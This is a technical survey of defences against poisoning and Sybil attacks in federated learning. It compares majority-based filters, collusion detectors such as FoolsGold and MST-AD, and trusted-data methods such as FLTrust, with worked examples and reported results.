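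In *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Co-Utility*, Domingo-Ferrer, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2021) try to make new identities less useful by starting every newcomer at a reputation of zero. In their tests, the server discarded half of the updates from zero-reputation clients without examining them. A client that had been sending mostly bad updates and then switched to good ones needed about 260 rounds to reach the reputation of the honest clients. The delay makes each fake identity harder to establish, but honest newcomers have to wait too. The system also assumes that most participants want a good model, and Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could disrupt training if most of the updates the server receives are bad and push in the same direction.

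## What training without honest clients produces, and whether it can be undone

Federated averaging can run as long as the server receives updates to combine each round, even if attackers supply all of them. If a filter rejects or bans every honest client, training continues and produces a model that fits the attackers' data.

### Why the server sees nothing wrong

When the honest clients leave, most of the figures a server can compute from updates improve. In the earlier example of seven identical attackers and three honest clients, AFA stops rejecting updates after it bans the honest clients, and the remaining updates all agree. An operator would see the same pattern if the server had correctly banned three attackers.

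The losses that clients report can be just as misleading. Suppose nine clients measure the shared model's loss on their own data, and seven of them hold flipped labels:

| Shared model | Loss for each of 2 honest clients | Loss for each of 7 attackers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has learned the correct labels | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.06 |
| Has learned the flipped labels | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.94 |

The average loss falls by more than half as the model becomes useless to honest clients, even if the attackers report their losses truthfully.

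Testing the model on correctly labelled examples would expose an attack that affects every class. An operator who looked only at overall accuracy could still miss a targeted attack.

### What plain averaging preserves

Plain averaging leaves honest clients with a combined weight of 1 − β, while a filter that rejects them all reduces it to zero. Let $\bar g$ be the average honest gradient and $\bar a$ the average gradient that attackers send. If clients have equal weights, the plain average is

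$$(1-\beta)\,\bar g + \beta\,\bar a = \bar g + \beta\,(\bar a - \bar g)$$

The error from plain averaging is therefore β times the gap between the two groups. A filter that keeps only attackers has an error equal to the whole gap, so with 70% attackers, the error from plain averaging is 30% lower than the filter's.

This helps little if attackers can send updates of any size, because they can make the gap as large as they like. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers who change labels but otherwise follow the training protocol. It proves that, for a common type of classifier, false labels can shift a client's gradient by at most some amount $A$. With plain averaging, the squared gradient that remains after long training is at most proportional to $\beta^2 A^2$, for any β below 1.

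Robust rules such as the trimmed mean have no guarantee once β reaches one half, and below that their guarantee can be weaker than plain averaging's. If honest clients differ from one another about as much as attackers differ from them, the trimmed mean's bound is larger than plain averaging's by a factor of $1/(1-2\beta)^2$, ignoring constants, which is 25 at β = 0.4.

But a limit on the gradient does not guarantee correct answers. Suppose both groups hold the same kinds of images and all the attackers relabel 0s as 1s. Under plain averaging, a fraction β of the 0s are labeled 1, and a well-trained classifier predicts the more common label. Once β exceeds one half, it classifies every 0 as a 1.

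The result changes if the attackers do not agree on a false label. If 60% of clients are attackers and they spread their false labels evenly over nine classes, each false label gets 6.7% of the labels and the correct one gets 40%. Plain averaging then still gives the right answer, whereas a filter that removed the honest clients would leave no correct labels. Averaging also keeps any class that only honest clients have data for.

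Peng and colleagues tested attacker shares of only 10% to 30%, and plain averaging was not always the most accurate method. With one label flipper among ten clients and extremely skewed MNIST data, plain averaging reached 85.1% accuracy and the trimmed mean 72.6%. Even without an attack, the trimmed mean reached only 80.1% on the same data, compared with 94.6% for averaging. But when the data were less skewed, FABA, a filter that drops the updates farthest from the average, reached 94.3% under attack, compared with 83.3% for averaging.

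### Is a filter worse than no filter?

Ranjan, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Securing Federated Learning against Overwhelming Collusive Attackers*, compared plain averaging with two defences, the geometric median and FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another. They trained 50 clients for 30 rounds on moderately skewed data from MNIST or FMNIST, while 5% to 70% of the clients swapped two labels (0 and 1, or T-shirt and trouser).

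With 70% attackers, both defences had a higher training loss than plain averaging. Ranjan and colleagues attribute this mainly to the defences wrongly eliminating honest clients, which strengthened the attack. Their attack success rates offer only weak support for this explanation:

| Attacker share | MNIST: averaging | MNIST: geometric median | MNIST: FoolsGold | FMNIST: averaging | FMNIST: geometric median | FMNIST: FoolsGold |
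|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 34% | 1.5% | 0% | 8.5% | 4.3% | 6% |
| 50% | 25.1% | 25% | 3.4% | 82.5% | 47.5% | 43.2% |
| 55% | 60.2% | 42.7% | 36.7% | 71.3% | 51.9% | 71.1% |
| 60% | 100% | 74.4% | 77.4% | 67.9% | 62.5% | 66.2% |
| 65% | 99.7% | 78.5% | 88% | 70.2% | 74% | 70.5% |
| 70% | 96.4% | 94.9% | 100% | 71.7% | 76.3% | 76.3% |

On MNIST, FoolsGold did much better than averaging at 55% attackers but slightly worse at 70%, where the geometric median still did slightly better than averaging. On FMNIST, both defences did worse than averaging at 65% and 70%, but by less than five percentage points. Averaging's own results vary by more than that, as its attack success rate on FMNIST fell from 82.5% to 67.9% when the attacker share rose from 50% to 60%. The tables don't show the spread over repeated runs, so the small differences at 70% may be due to chance.

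The proposed cause also does not fit the geometric median, which removes no clients, although it can still leave an honest minority without influence. FoolsGold can reduce an honest client's weight to almost nothing, but Ranjan and colleagues do not count how often it did. They report that on MNIST, FoolsGold never identified all the attackers when their share was 40% or more. The attackers it missed could have caused the high success rates even if every honest client had kept its full weight.

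The closest later test, in Das and Sen's *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026), compared the same three methods under a different attack, in which attackers replaced every label with the next one, so that a 3 became a 4. On MNIST with 40% attackers, accuracy was about 94% with FoolsGold, 93% with averaging and 88% with the geometric median. As the attacker share approached one half, averaging did best, at 81%, while FoolsGold fell below 77% and the geometric median fell to 71%.

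With 70% attackers, all three methods had an accuracy below 2%. Guessing would give 10%, so the models had probably learned the attackers' labels and would have looked accurate when tested on the attackers' data. Honest clients still had about 30% of the weight under plain averaging, but this did not help because the attackers all used the same false labels. Das and Sen do not count wrongly excluded clients either, so neither comparison isolates the damage done by removing them.

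### Smaller weights instead of bans

*FLARE* reduces the weight of suspicious clients before it excludes them. Every client starts with a score of 0.5. The score rises by 0.05 after normal behaviour and falls by 0.15 after suspicious behaviour, so it declines over time if the server flags the client in more than a quarter of rounds. The server compares the score with a threshold that changes during training:

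$$\Theta = 0.5 + 0.4\,c - 0.5\,r$$

Here $c$ measures how far the model has converged and $r$ is the share of clients that the server has recently flagged. The server gives full weight to clients with scores above Θ, gives less weight to those between Θ/2 and Θ, and excludes those below Θ/2.

The last term lowers the cut-off when the server flags many clients, to avoid excluding too many during an attack. For an honest minority, this delays exclusion by only one round. Suppose the server flags all the honest clients and only them in each round. Since they are less than half of all clients, $r$ stays below 0.5 and the cut-off Θ/2 stays above 0.125. After three rounds an honest client's score is 0.05, so the server excludes it. With a fixed Θ of 0.5, the server would exclude it after two rounds.

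It is less certain that *FLARE* would flag the honest clients in the first place. Its score combines how consistent a client's updates are over time, how far they lie from the average update, and how regularly the client takes part. Only the distance from the average depends directly on which group is larger. If clients form two tight groups and 70% are attackers, honest clients lie 2.3 times as far from the average as attackers do. The server also gives more weight to whichever measure best separates low-scoring clients from the rest, which could reinforce an early mistake.

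*FLARE* assumes that attackers are a minority, and its tests cover shares of 5% to 30%. On CIFAR-10, with attackers sending random noise, accuracy was 92.2% with 5% attackers and 85.1% with 30%. Without the gradual weights, it was 83.5% and 76.7%. Because the weights already added almost nine points with 5% attackers, much of their benefit probably came from keeping useful updates from honest clients. This supports using gradual weights when most clients are honest, but it does not show that they are safe when most are attackers.

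### Restoring an earlier model

*Fast, Private, and Protected* can undo a harmful round. The server saves each approved model and asks a sample of clients to measure the next model's loss on their own data. If the average loss rises by more than 25%, the server discards the new model and restores the saved one. It also multiplies the reputation of every client that took part in the round by 0.85. A good round multiplies reputation by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1, so one good round makes up for one bad round. An honest client can keep its reputation as long as no more than about 53% of its rounds are bad.

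In the main tests, one of the 12 clients was an attacker that sent either noise or reversed updates. Accuracy still approached 80%, the level reached without an attack. The attacker's reputation score fell to about 0.05, while those of honest clients stayed at 0.85 or above.

If most clients are attackers, the same procedure can protect the poisoned model. In the earlier example with nine clients, learning the flipped labels lowers the average loss from 2.06 to 0.94, so the server accepts the change. If honest clients later corrected the model, the average loss would more than double. The server would then discard the correction and penalise the clients that sent it.

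A single attacker could also force a rollback by misreporting its loss, which the tests did not cover. If the last approved average loss was 1 and eight of nine clients still report 1, the ninth can force a rollback by reporting anything above 3.25. Attackers can also do damage gradually, because each approved model's loss becomes the baseline for the next. Ten consecutive increases of just under 25% would raise the loss about ninefold without triggering a rollback.

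Another way to repair a model is unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular clients after training. *FedUP* (2025) does this by pruning parts of the model, and its proof requires honest clients to be a strict majority. If the server has mistaken honest clients for attackers, unlearning their contributions would make the model worse.

A saved model is still useful if the operator later finds outside evidence of which clients were honest. The operator can then restore the model, but must also readmit those clients and stop the filter from rejecting them again.

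### Permanent bans only on proof

A server could also reserve permanent bans for behaviour that no honest client would show. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) applies this principle in a system without a central server. Committees of four to six clients check each update and publish their votes, along with the measurements behind those votes, on a shared ledger. The system permanently removes a client only if the ledger proves that the client broke the protocol, for example by copying another client's update or casting a vote that contradicts its own published measurements.

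An update that merely looks unusual lowers the client's reputation and can lead to a suspension. The first suspension lasts 5 rounds, and later ones last 10, 20 and 40. After each suspension, the client returns with its initial reputation.

This kind of proof does not depend on a majority. In one test, 9 of 20 clients voted against every update they checked. The system removed all nine without removing any honest clients, and accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 77.6% without an attack. But a client that trains on flipped labels and follows the protocol breaks no rule that the ledger can check. To catch such clients, PoCQ still compares each update with the median of the other updates the committee member holds.

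PoCQ made fewer mistakes than two other systems, VBFL and LBFL, when most clients were honest. Abed and colleagues ran five attacks on skewed medical images, each with 4 attackers among 20 clients. In total, PoCQ suspended 4 of 80 honest clients and 8 of 20 attackers. VBFL and LBFL each excluded 12 attackers, but VBFL also excluded 25 honest clients and LBFL excluded 42.

They then increased the number of attackers, which gave an unusually direct measurement of honest exclusion:

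| Attackers among 20 clients | Attack | Honest updates excluded | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Reversed updates | 11% | 77.6% |
| 10 | Reversed updates | 96% | 13.2% |
| 11 | Independent random noise | Under 1% | 73.1% |

With ten attackers sending reversed updates, the system excluded almost every honest update, and accuracy fell close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine classes. Reversed updates point in a common direction, so they can pull the median towards the attackers. Random noise does not form a competing group, so the system withstood it even when most clients were attackers. Abed and colleagues conclude that PoCQ works only if fewer than half of the clients are attackers.

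The temporary suspensions would do little to help an honest minority. If an honest client is rejected every time it takes part, its reputation falls below the limit after three rejections, once an initial five-round grace period ends. It would spend 35 of the first 50 rounds suspended, and the committees would reject its updates in the others. But unlike a banned client, it could recover without an operator's help if the attackers leave.

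Removing attackers can still leave a system more exposed if it also suspends honest clients. Another test combined six clients that voted dishonestly with four that poisoned their updates. The system removed all six dishonest voters but also suspended four honest clients. The poisoners then made up 4 of the 10 active clients, when they would have been 4 of 14 if the honest clients had stayed, and accuracy fell to 67.7%.

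### Limiting removals and stopping training

An operator can limit the damage from a mistaken filter by capping the total number of clients it may remove. To guarantee that some honest clients remain, the cap must be below the number of honest clients, which the operator does not know. A cap of half of all clients is enough to remove every attacker if most clients are honest, but if 55 of 100 clients are attackers, it allows the server to ban all 45 honest clients.

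A lower cap protects honest clients and attackers alike. Suppose the server may remove at most 20 of 100 clients:

| Attackers at the start | Clients removed | Attacker share afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 attackers | 12.5% |
| 55 | 20 honest clients | 69% |

In the second case, 25 honest clients remain, but the filter can still reject their updates every round. The cap makes later recovery easier but doesn't necessarily improve the current model.

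Stopping training when the server flags too many clients is more useful because it lets the operator investigate. A high number of flags can indicate a problem even when there are no attackers. In *AntiFLipper* (2025), a simple rule based on the accuracy clients reported excluded an average of 18.3 out of 20 clients, all of them honest, when the data were severely skewed. In Abed and colleagues' tests, LBFL excluded 81% of honest clients' updates when nobody was attacking. An automatic stop at 25% would have caught both problems early.

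The limit should count clients removed over the whole of training, since a server that bans one client per round never flags many at once. The limit will sometimes stop a filter that is working correctly, for example when 30% of clients really are attackers. The operator then needs outside evidence to decide whom to readmit.

An attacker who controls a quarter of the clients could also trigger the stop on purpose by sending obviously harmful updates, which would halt training without having to corrupt the model. *FedUP* limits how often the server can start unlearning, for a similar reason. In a consortium of ten hospitals, an operator can contact each member and resume training after a false alarm, but in a system with open enrolment, an attacker could create enough fake clients to stop training repeatedly.

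## Defences that look for collusion instead of outliers

Attackers who share a goal often send updates that resemble one another more than honest clients' updates do. Multi-Krum and similar filters treat this resemblance as a sign of honesty, so a tight group of attackers can defeat them. A defence can instead treat it as a sign of collusion. *ProDiGy* (2025), which proposes a defence based on both proximity and dissimilarity, describes these two approaches as the difference between Byzantine and Sybil defences.

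Defences that look for collusion rely on attackers being more alike than honest clients, rather than on an honest majority. Each additional Sybil gives the server another update to compare with the rest, so a larger attack can be easier to detect. Suppose that any two Sybils have a 10% chance of looking suspiciously alike, independently of other pairs. A Sybil with one partner then has a 10% chance of being caught, while one with 20 partners has an 88% chance.

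### How FoolsGold weights clients

FoolsGold, which Fung and colleagues introduced in 2018, gives each client a weight between 0 and 1 in every round. It bans nobody and does not need a guess at the number of attackers. The server does need to see individual updates, which rules out secure aggregation. Each round has five steps:

1. **History.** The server adds up all the updates that client $i$ has sent so far, $H_i = \sum_t \Delta_{i,t}$. Training on small random batches makes single updates noisy, and the sum shows more clearly where a client is pushing the model.
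2. **Similarity.** It computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ of every pair of histories, and notes each client's highest value, $v_i = \max_j c_{ij}$. Cosine similarity ignores the length of an update, which attackers can change without weakening their attack much.
3. **Pardoning.** An honest client may partly resemble a Sybil, for example because it holds data from the class under attack. If $v_j > v_i$, the server multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$, so a client is penalised less for resembling one that has an even closer match elsewhere.
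4. **Rescaling.** Each client's score is $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j c_{ij}$. The server divides all scores by the highest one, so at least one client keeps its full weight.
5. **Logit.** The server pushes the scores towards 0 or 1, and cuts off anything outside that range:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$$

The new model is the old one plus $\sum_i \alpha_i \Delta_{i,t}$. In the tests, κ was 1, so a rescaled score below 0.38 becomes 0 and a score above 0.62 becomes 1.

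In an example with one honest client and two Sybils, the Sybils' histories have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, and the honest client's history has a similarity of 0.3 to each of theirs.

| Step | Honest client | Each Sybil |
|---|---|---|
| Highest similarity | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| After pardoning | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Score | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| After rescaling | 1 | 0.11 |
| Final weight | 1 | 0 |

The honest client determines the new model even though it is outnumbered two to one. The weights would be the same with 990 equally similar Sybils, because each client's score depends on its closest match and not on how many matches it has.

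Fung and colleagues' proof that training converges also assumes nothing about the share of attackers. With κ = 1, it requires that honest clients' long-run updates have similarities of at most 0.38 and Sybils' at least 0.62.

### Tests with up to 99% Sybils

In Fung and colleagues' most extreme test of FoolsGold, 990 Sybils trained on images of 1s labelled as 7s, while ten honest clients each held images of only one MNIST digit. They report that FoolsGold prevented the attack and kept accuracy high. Without a defence, two Sybils were enough to make the model label 96.2% of 1s as 7s, because only one honest client held any 1s.

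FoolsGold also blocked most smaller attacks on handwritten digits, faces, network traffic and product reviews. When five Sybils tried every possible pair of digits in turn, the highest attack success rate was 2%.

The researchers then switched off parts of the method one at a time:

- Without the history, five Sybils succeeded when they trained on one example at a time and labelled a fifth of their data correctly, which made their single updates vary more.
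- Without pardoning, attacks on the network-traffic data still failed, but errors on the targeted class rose. This suggests that the server was penalising honest clients that held data from that class.
- Without the logit step, the 990 Sybils succeeded. A small weight for each Sybil is enough when there are so many. At 0.11 each, as in the example, their combined weight would be about 109, compared with at most 10 for the honest clients.

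FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, because no other client was sending similar malicious updates. In one single-attacker test, on network traffic, it penalised an honest client for supposedly colluding with the attacker. In a different test, the attacker tried to plant a backdoor that would make the model answer 7. The backdoor failed, but accuracy fell below 80% because the model rarely recognised real 7s.

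Fung and colleagues recommend pairing FoolsGold with a filter for lone attackers. They combined it with Multi-Krum, configured for one attacker, and the pair stopped a lone attacker and five Sybils at the same time, which neither method did alone. But adding Multi-Krum brings back the risk of rejecting an unusual honest client.

### Cutting the correlation graph

Ranjan and colleagues proposed two other ways to find colluding attackers, MST-AD and Density-AD. Both start from a graph in which every client is a point and every pair of clients has a link. The strength of a link is the correlation $r$ between the two clients' updates, which like cosine similarity runs from −1 to 1. The methods assume that the links have a fixed order:

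$$r_{\text{attacker–honest}} < r_{\text{honest–honest}} < r_{\text{attacker–attacker}}$$

Ranjan and colleagues based this on a test on FMNIST with 50 clients, a quarter of them attackers. They acknowledge that some pairs did not follow the order.

MST-AD builds a maximum spanning tree, the strongest set of links that connects all the clients without forming a loop. The server goes through the links from strongest to weakest and adds each one unless it would close a loop. It then cuts the weakest link in the tree, splitting the clients into two groups. It labels the group with the higher average correlation as attackers and excludes their updates from the average.

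If the assumed order holds for every pair, MST-AD identifies all the attackers and no honest clients. With seven attackers and three honest clients, the server first connects the attackers to each other with six links, then the honest clients with two. A ninth link, between an attacker and an honest client, joins the two groups. It is the weakest link in the tree, so cutting it separates the attackers from the honest clients. The same argument works for any attacker share, provided there are at least two attackers.

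Density-AD checks clients one at a time and removes a client from the graph if doing so raises the average correlation among the rest. It then compares the removed clients with the remaining ones and labels the more strongly correlated group as attackers.

Both methods did well when attackers made up 50% to 70% of clients. On MNIST, the attack success rate was always 0%. On FMNIST, it was 0.8% to 1.8% with MST-AD and 0.5% to 0.8% with Density-AD, compared with 68% or more with plain averaging. The first round in which MST-AD identified every attacker ranged from round 2 to round 28 of 30, and for Density-AD it ranged from round 9 to round 21.

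On FMNIST, the attack success rate was lower at 70% attackers than at 10% with both methods. Ranjan and colleagues calculate this rate by dividing by the number of labels the attackers flipped, and they point out that this number grows with the attacker share. The lower rate therefore does not show that detection became easier.

### A method that always finds attackers

MST-AD always cuts the tree into two groups and labels one of them as attackers, even when nobody is attacking. Density-AD also always labels a group as attackers.

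Suppose that all 50 clients are honest and one has unusual data. Its link to the tree is probably the weakest, so the server cuts it, leaving that client in a group by itself with no links. If the software counts its average correlation as zero, the other 49 clients have the higher average, and the server excludes all of them. The same thing would happen with a single attacker, which is why the requirement of at least two attackers matters.

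An unusual honest client can cause the same failure during a real attack. Suppose the strongest link between an attacker and an honest client is 0.1, and one honest client has no link above 0.05. Cutting the weakest link then isolates that client. The attackers and the remaining honest clients form the other group, which the server excludes.

Ranjan and colleagues' results start at 5% attackers, so they don't show how often such errors occur without an attack. The methods repeat the calculation every round, which limits the harm from one mistake. Using their outputs in a reputation system that bans clients would be much riskier.

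### Does FoolsGold work when attackers are the majority?

The two papers disagree about this. Fung and colleagues report success with 99% Sybils. In Ranjan and colleagues' MNIST tests, as in Das and Sen's, FoolsGold failed with 70% attackers. The experiments differed in several ways:

| | 990-Sybil test (2018) | Graph paper's test (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 10 honest, 990 Sybils | 50 in total, 15 of them honest at the highest attacker share |
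| Honest clients' data | One digit each | A moderately skewed mix of digits |
| Attackers' data | 1s labelled as 7s | Separate mixes of digits, with 0s and 1s swapped |
| Model | One layer | Five layers |
| Training | 3,000 single steps | 30 rounds |

The most important difference between the tests is probably the data. In the 2018 test, honest clients had no digits in common and the Sybils all trained on the same kind of example, which made the two groups as easy as possible to tell apart. In the 2022 test, attackers labelled eight of the ten digits correctly, which meant that much of their training matched that of honest clients. The honest clients also had more in common with one another than in 2018.

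A narrower gap in similarity harms FoolsGold more than MST-AD. Suppose attackers have a similarity of 0.8 to one another, honest clients 0.7, and mixed pairs 0.6. FoolsGold gives attackers a score of 0.2 and honest clients 0.3. Rescaling turns these into 0.67 and 1, and the logit step raises both to full weight. The server then counts every attacker's update in full, as plain averaging would. MST-AD uses only the order of the similarities, so it would still separate the groups perfectly.

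In this example FoolsGold fails by keeping attackers, not by eliminating honest clients, which is the explanation that Ranjan and colleagues prefer.

However, similar data cannot be the whole explanation. Fung and colleagues also tested five Sybils against ten honest clients while varying how much the clients' data overlapped. The attack success rate stayed below 1% even when every client held a random sample of all classes. With a similar share of attackers (35%), Ranjan and colleagues found rates of 0% on MNIST and 1.2% on FMNIST. The two papers' results therefore conflict only when attackers are the majority, a case Fung and colleagues tested only with one digit per honest client.

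It is unclear why FoolsGold did so much worse with 60% attackers than with 50% in Ranjan and colleagues' MNIST tests, since the similarity of two updates does not directly depend on the number of attackers. One possible cause is feedback through the shared model. Once the model has learned the swapped labels, attackers have little left to change, while honest clients are all correcting the same error, so their updates become more alike. Ranjan and colleagues report that FoolsGold's loss on MNIST jumped suddenly after the first few rounds, which would fit this explanation, but neither paper tracks the similarities over time.

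The two groups may also have used different versions of FoolsGold. Fung and colleagues left out the update history in most of their tests, and Ranjan and colleagues do not list their settings. Running the same code on both data splits, with the same attacker majority, would settle much of the disagreement.

### Attackers who do not look alike

Attackers can avoid detection by making their updates less alike. *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, the 2020 version of the FoolsGold paper by Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, describes three kinds of Sybil. "Clones" train on the same data, "act-alikes" train on different data, and "clowns" make up their updates without training. FoolsGold is meant for clones that stay in the system and carry out targeted attacks. Sybils that leave and return under new names can prevent the server from linking their histories.

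Attackers who make their updates differ usually lose some influence, because the differences do not advance their shared goal. One exception is when they vary only parameters that hardly affect the model's answers. FoolsGold can counter this by weighting the most important parameters more heavily when it compares updates, which stopped the attack on MNIST. But when Fung and colleagues compared only 1% of parameters, honest clients began to look like colluders too.

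They also estimated how many Sybils an attacker would need if the attacker knew how FoolsGold works and withheld updates that would look too similar. Keeping the similarity below 0.01, the attacker would need at least ten Sybils for each honest client with correct examples of the targeted class. Under plain averaging, the attacker would need slightly more than one. FoolsGold caught Sybils that allowed a similarity above 0.27.

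Needing ten times as many identities is a serious obstacle for an attacker only if identities are expensive. At Mozaffari and colleagues' assumed price of \$1 per fake client, overcoming 3,400 opposing clients would cost about \$34,000 instead of \$3,401. The tenfold ratio comes from a small experiment with two Sybils on MNIST, so it may be quite different elsewhere, but it suggests that FoolsGold works best together with checks on who can enrol.

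Tertulino and colleagues tested FoolsGold on their simulated hospitals in 2026, using its basic rule without parameter weighting. It stopped Sybils that resembled one another but failed against Sybils with individually altered updates.

Attackers may also send different updates simply because they do not coordinate. *XFED* studies compromised devices that share a goal but never communicate, so each computes its harmful update from its own data. With 20% of clients attacking in this way, accuracy under FoolsGold fell by 36 percentage points on MNIST, 54 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on Fashion-MNIST. Three well-known coordinated attacks each lowered accuracy on MNIST by less than 5 points, which suggests that coordination exposed them.

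FoolsGold was also unreliable as the number of uncoordinated attackers changed. On MNIST it did badly with few attackers, improved as their number rose, and then got worse again. The tests stopped at 30% attackers, so they do not show what an uncoordinated majority could do. FoolsGold was not designed for untargeted attacks of this kind.

*More is Better (Mostly)* (2022) tested FoolsGold against backdoor attacks on models that classify graphs, including cases where attackers were the majority. FoolsGold failed to detect the attackers, and results were similar whether most clients were honest or malicious. The paper suggests that the attackers' updates varied enough to blend in with honest ones. With only one attacker, FoolsGold made the backdoor considerably more successful, possibly because it gave that client more weight than the others.

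An attacker may therefore do better with fewer identities. Werthenbach and Pouwelse found this with SybilWall, a version of FoolsGold for networks without a central server. Each participant combines its neighbours' models and passes on information about more distant models, which helps others spot matching Sybils. Attacks were less successful when Sybils had more connections to honest participants. SybilWall still cannot stop a single attacker, and backdoors slowly grew stronger during training.

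### Honest clients who do look alike

Honest clients with near-identical data can lose their influence under any of these methods. In the three-client example, suppose the two similar clients are honest hospitals with similar patients and the third is an attacker. The similarities are the same as before, so FoolsGold gives the hospitals a weight of 0 and the attacker a weight of 1. As with majority rules, the updates alone cannot show which group is honest.

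Honest clients can be excluded even when there are no attackers. Suppose three honest clients have pairwise similarities of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.8. The two most alike get a weight of 0, and the third keeps its full weight. Rescaling protects honest clients only if they are all about equally similar to one another.

Fung and colleagues' tests with random samples of all classes suggest that this is less common than it might seem, because random training batches make updates differ even between similar clients. The history could weaken that protection, because adding up many rounds of updates averages out the randomness and leaves what the clients' data have in common.

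The risk also grows with the number of clients, because FoolsGold penalises each client for its single closest match. Suppose any two honest clients have a 0.1% chance of being near-duplicates. With 50 honest clients, the most that Fung and colleagues tested, about 5% would have a near-duplicate, compared with about 63% if there were 1,000. Pardoning does not help, because it applies only when the other client has an even closer match elsewhere.

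Comparing every pair of clients is also slow in a large system. Werthenbach and Pouwelse measured computation time and found that it grew with the square of the number of clients. With 1,000 clients, there are 499,500 pairs to compare.

### Combining both kinds of test

Neither kind of test catches every attacker, so an operator might want to use both. Wan, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning*, explain why simply running one after the other does not work. A collusion test removes the updates that are most alike, and an outlier test removes those that are least alike. If the attackers use only one kind of attack, the test meant for the other kind still removes someone, probably an honest client.

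One defence uses a fixed similarity limit to detect collusion. The server rejects any client whose update has a cosine similarity above 0.8 to another client's. Honest updates reportedly do not reach this limit, even when the data are IID. If no pair exceeds it, the server rejects nobody, which avoids MST-AD's problem of always identifying some clients as attackers.

A second filter then looks for outliers among the remaining clients. To support these filters, the server chooses clients with good records more often and uses a neural network to clean up updates that look slightly distorted.

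Wan and colleagues tested the system on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, against a coordinated attack whose updates stay within the normal variation of honest ones. The system's accuracy was 75.5% without an attack, 74.8% with 10% attackers and 71.6% with 48%. The median's accuracy fell to 10% once attackers made up 40% of clients. With 30% attackers, removing the system's collusion test lowered accuracy by about 5 points under the coordinated attack, and removing its outlier test lowered accuracy by about 10 points under label flipping.

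An attacker majority could still defeat the combination by keeping its similarities just below 0.8. Its updates would pass the collusion test and go on to the outlier test. That test scores clients by their squared distance from the average along the direction in which updates vary most. If clients form two tight groups and 60% are attackers, honest clients score 2.25 times as high as attackers. On CIFAR-10, the server would remove the honest group if the angle between the two groups' average updates were 90 degrees or more. Those rejections would also count against honest clients when the server chose participants for later rounds.

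Wan and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy falls when attackers dominate. They write that without a "gold standard" for judging updates, the server can only assume that the majority is reliable.

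## Defences that judge updates against trusted data

A small set of correctly labelled examples can give the server the standard that Wan and colleagues found missing. The server can train on these examples and favour clients whose updates are close to its own, or test each client's model on them and favour those that perform well. In the earlier example, where five clients sent 0 and five sent 10, suppose that training on the server's examples gives about 2. The clients sending 0 are then more likely to be honest, even if 500 clients sent 10. The set can be far too small to train a good model, because the server only uses it to identify the right group.

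A defence that judges updates against trusted data doesn't need an honest majority, but it assumes that the trusted examples are correctly labelled and resemble honest clients' data. It can exclude honest clients whose updates conflict with those examples.

### Comparing directions

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, proposed the defence that later work most often uses as a baseline. In each round the server does the following:

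1. It trains the current model on its trusted dataset, by default 100 examples, just as a client would. This gives the server's own update, $\Delta_0$.
2. It gives each client a trust score, the cosine similarity between the client's update and its own, with negative values set to zero: $T_i = \max(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0))$.
3. It rescales every client's update to the length of $\Delta_0$, so that nobody gains influence by sending a large update.
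4. It takes the mean of the rescaled updates, weighted by trust score:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{\sum_j T_j}\sum_i T_i\,\frac{\|\Delta_0\|}{\|\Delta_i\|}\,\Delta_i$$

Take seven attackers who all send the same update and three honest clients whose updates each have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to the server's. The honest clients' scores add up to 1.8. The attackers' influence depends on how closely they agree with the server:

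| Attackers' similarity to the server's update | Attackers' total score | Attackers' share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | 28% |
| 0.3 | 2.1 | 54% |
| 0.6 | 4.2 | 70% |

In the first row, the three honest clients determine the new model, and 700 attackers would have no more influence than seven. In the second row, each attacker adds a little weight, so their number matters. Seventy attackers with a similarity of 0.1 would supply 80% of the average. FLTrust therefore stops a majority from defining what is normal, but a majority whose updates partly match the server's can still outweigh the honest clients.

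Attackers cannot make the average point against the server's update, because only updates with a positive similarity to it count. In the second row, the average moves 0.46 of its length in the server's direction, compared with 0.6 if only the honest clients counted.

Cao and colleagues tested each part of FLTrust on moderately skewed MNIST data with 20% attackers. The full method had an error of 5% to 6%, while a model trained only on the 100 trusted examples had an error of 21%. When the server kept negative scores, the error was 28% without an attack and about 90% with one. Without rescaling, the error rose to 94% when attackers sent enlarged updates. When the server included its own update in the average, the error was 94% under an attack designed against FLTrust.

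When the researchers then raised the share of attackers, FLTrust's accuracy under existing attacks on the same data stayed close to that of plain averaging without an attack until attackers exceeded 90% of clients. For the attack designed against FLTrust, one passage of the paper also puts this limit at 90%, while another gives only "over 40%". Across all six datasets, the limits given for that attack are mostly between 40% and 60%.

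The paper also proves that the final model stays within a bounded distance of the best one for any number of attackers. The proof assumes that the trusted examples and the clients' data come from the same distribution. It also assumes that the model's error has a single lowest point, which rules out neural networks. The bound shrinks as the server collects more trusted examples, but not as more honest clients join. So the proof doesn't establish that federated training beats training on the trusted examples alone, although the experiments suggest that it does.

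### Comparing losses

A server can also ask whether an update lowers the model's error on its trusted examples. Zeno and Zeno++, which Xie, Koyejo and Gupta introduced in 2019 and 2020, score updates in this way. Mai, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Robustness of Federated Learning via Server Learning*, use a version of the score:

$$s_i = -\langle \Delta_i, \nabla f_0(w)\rangle - \rho\,\|\Delta_i\|^2$$

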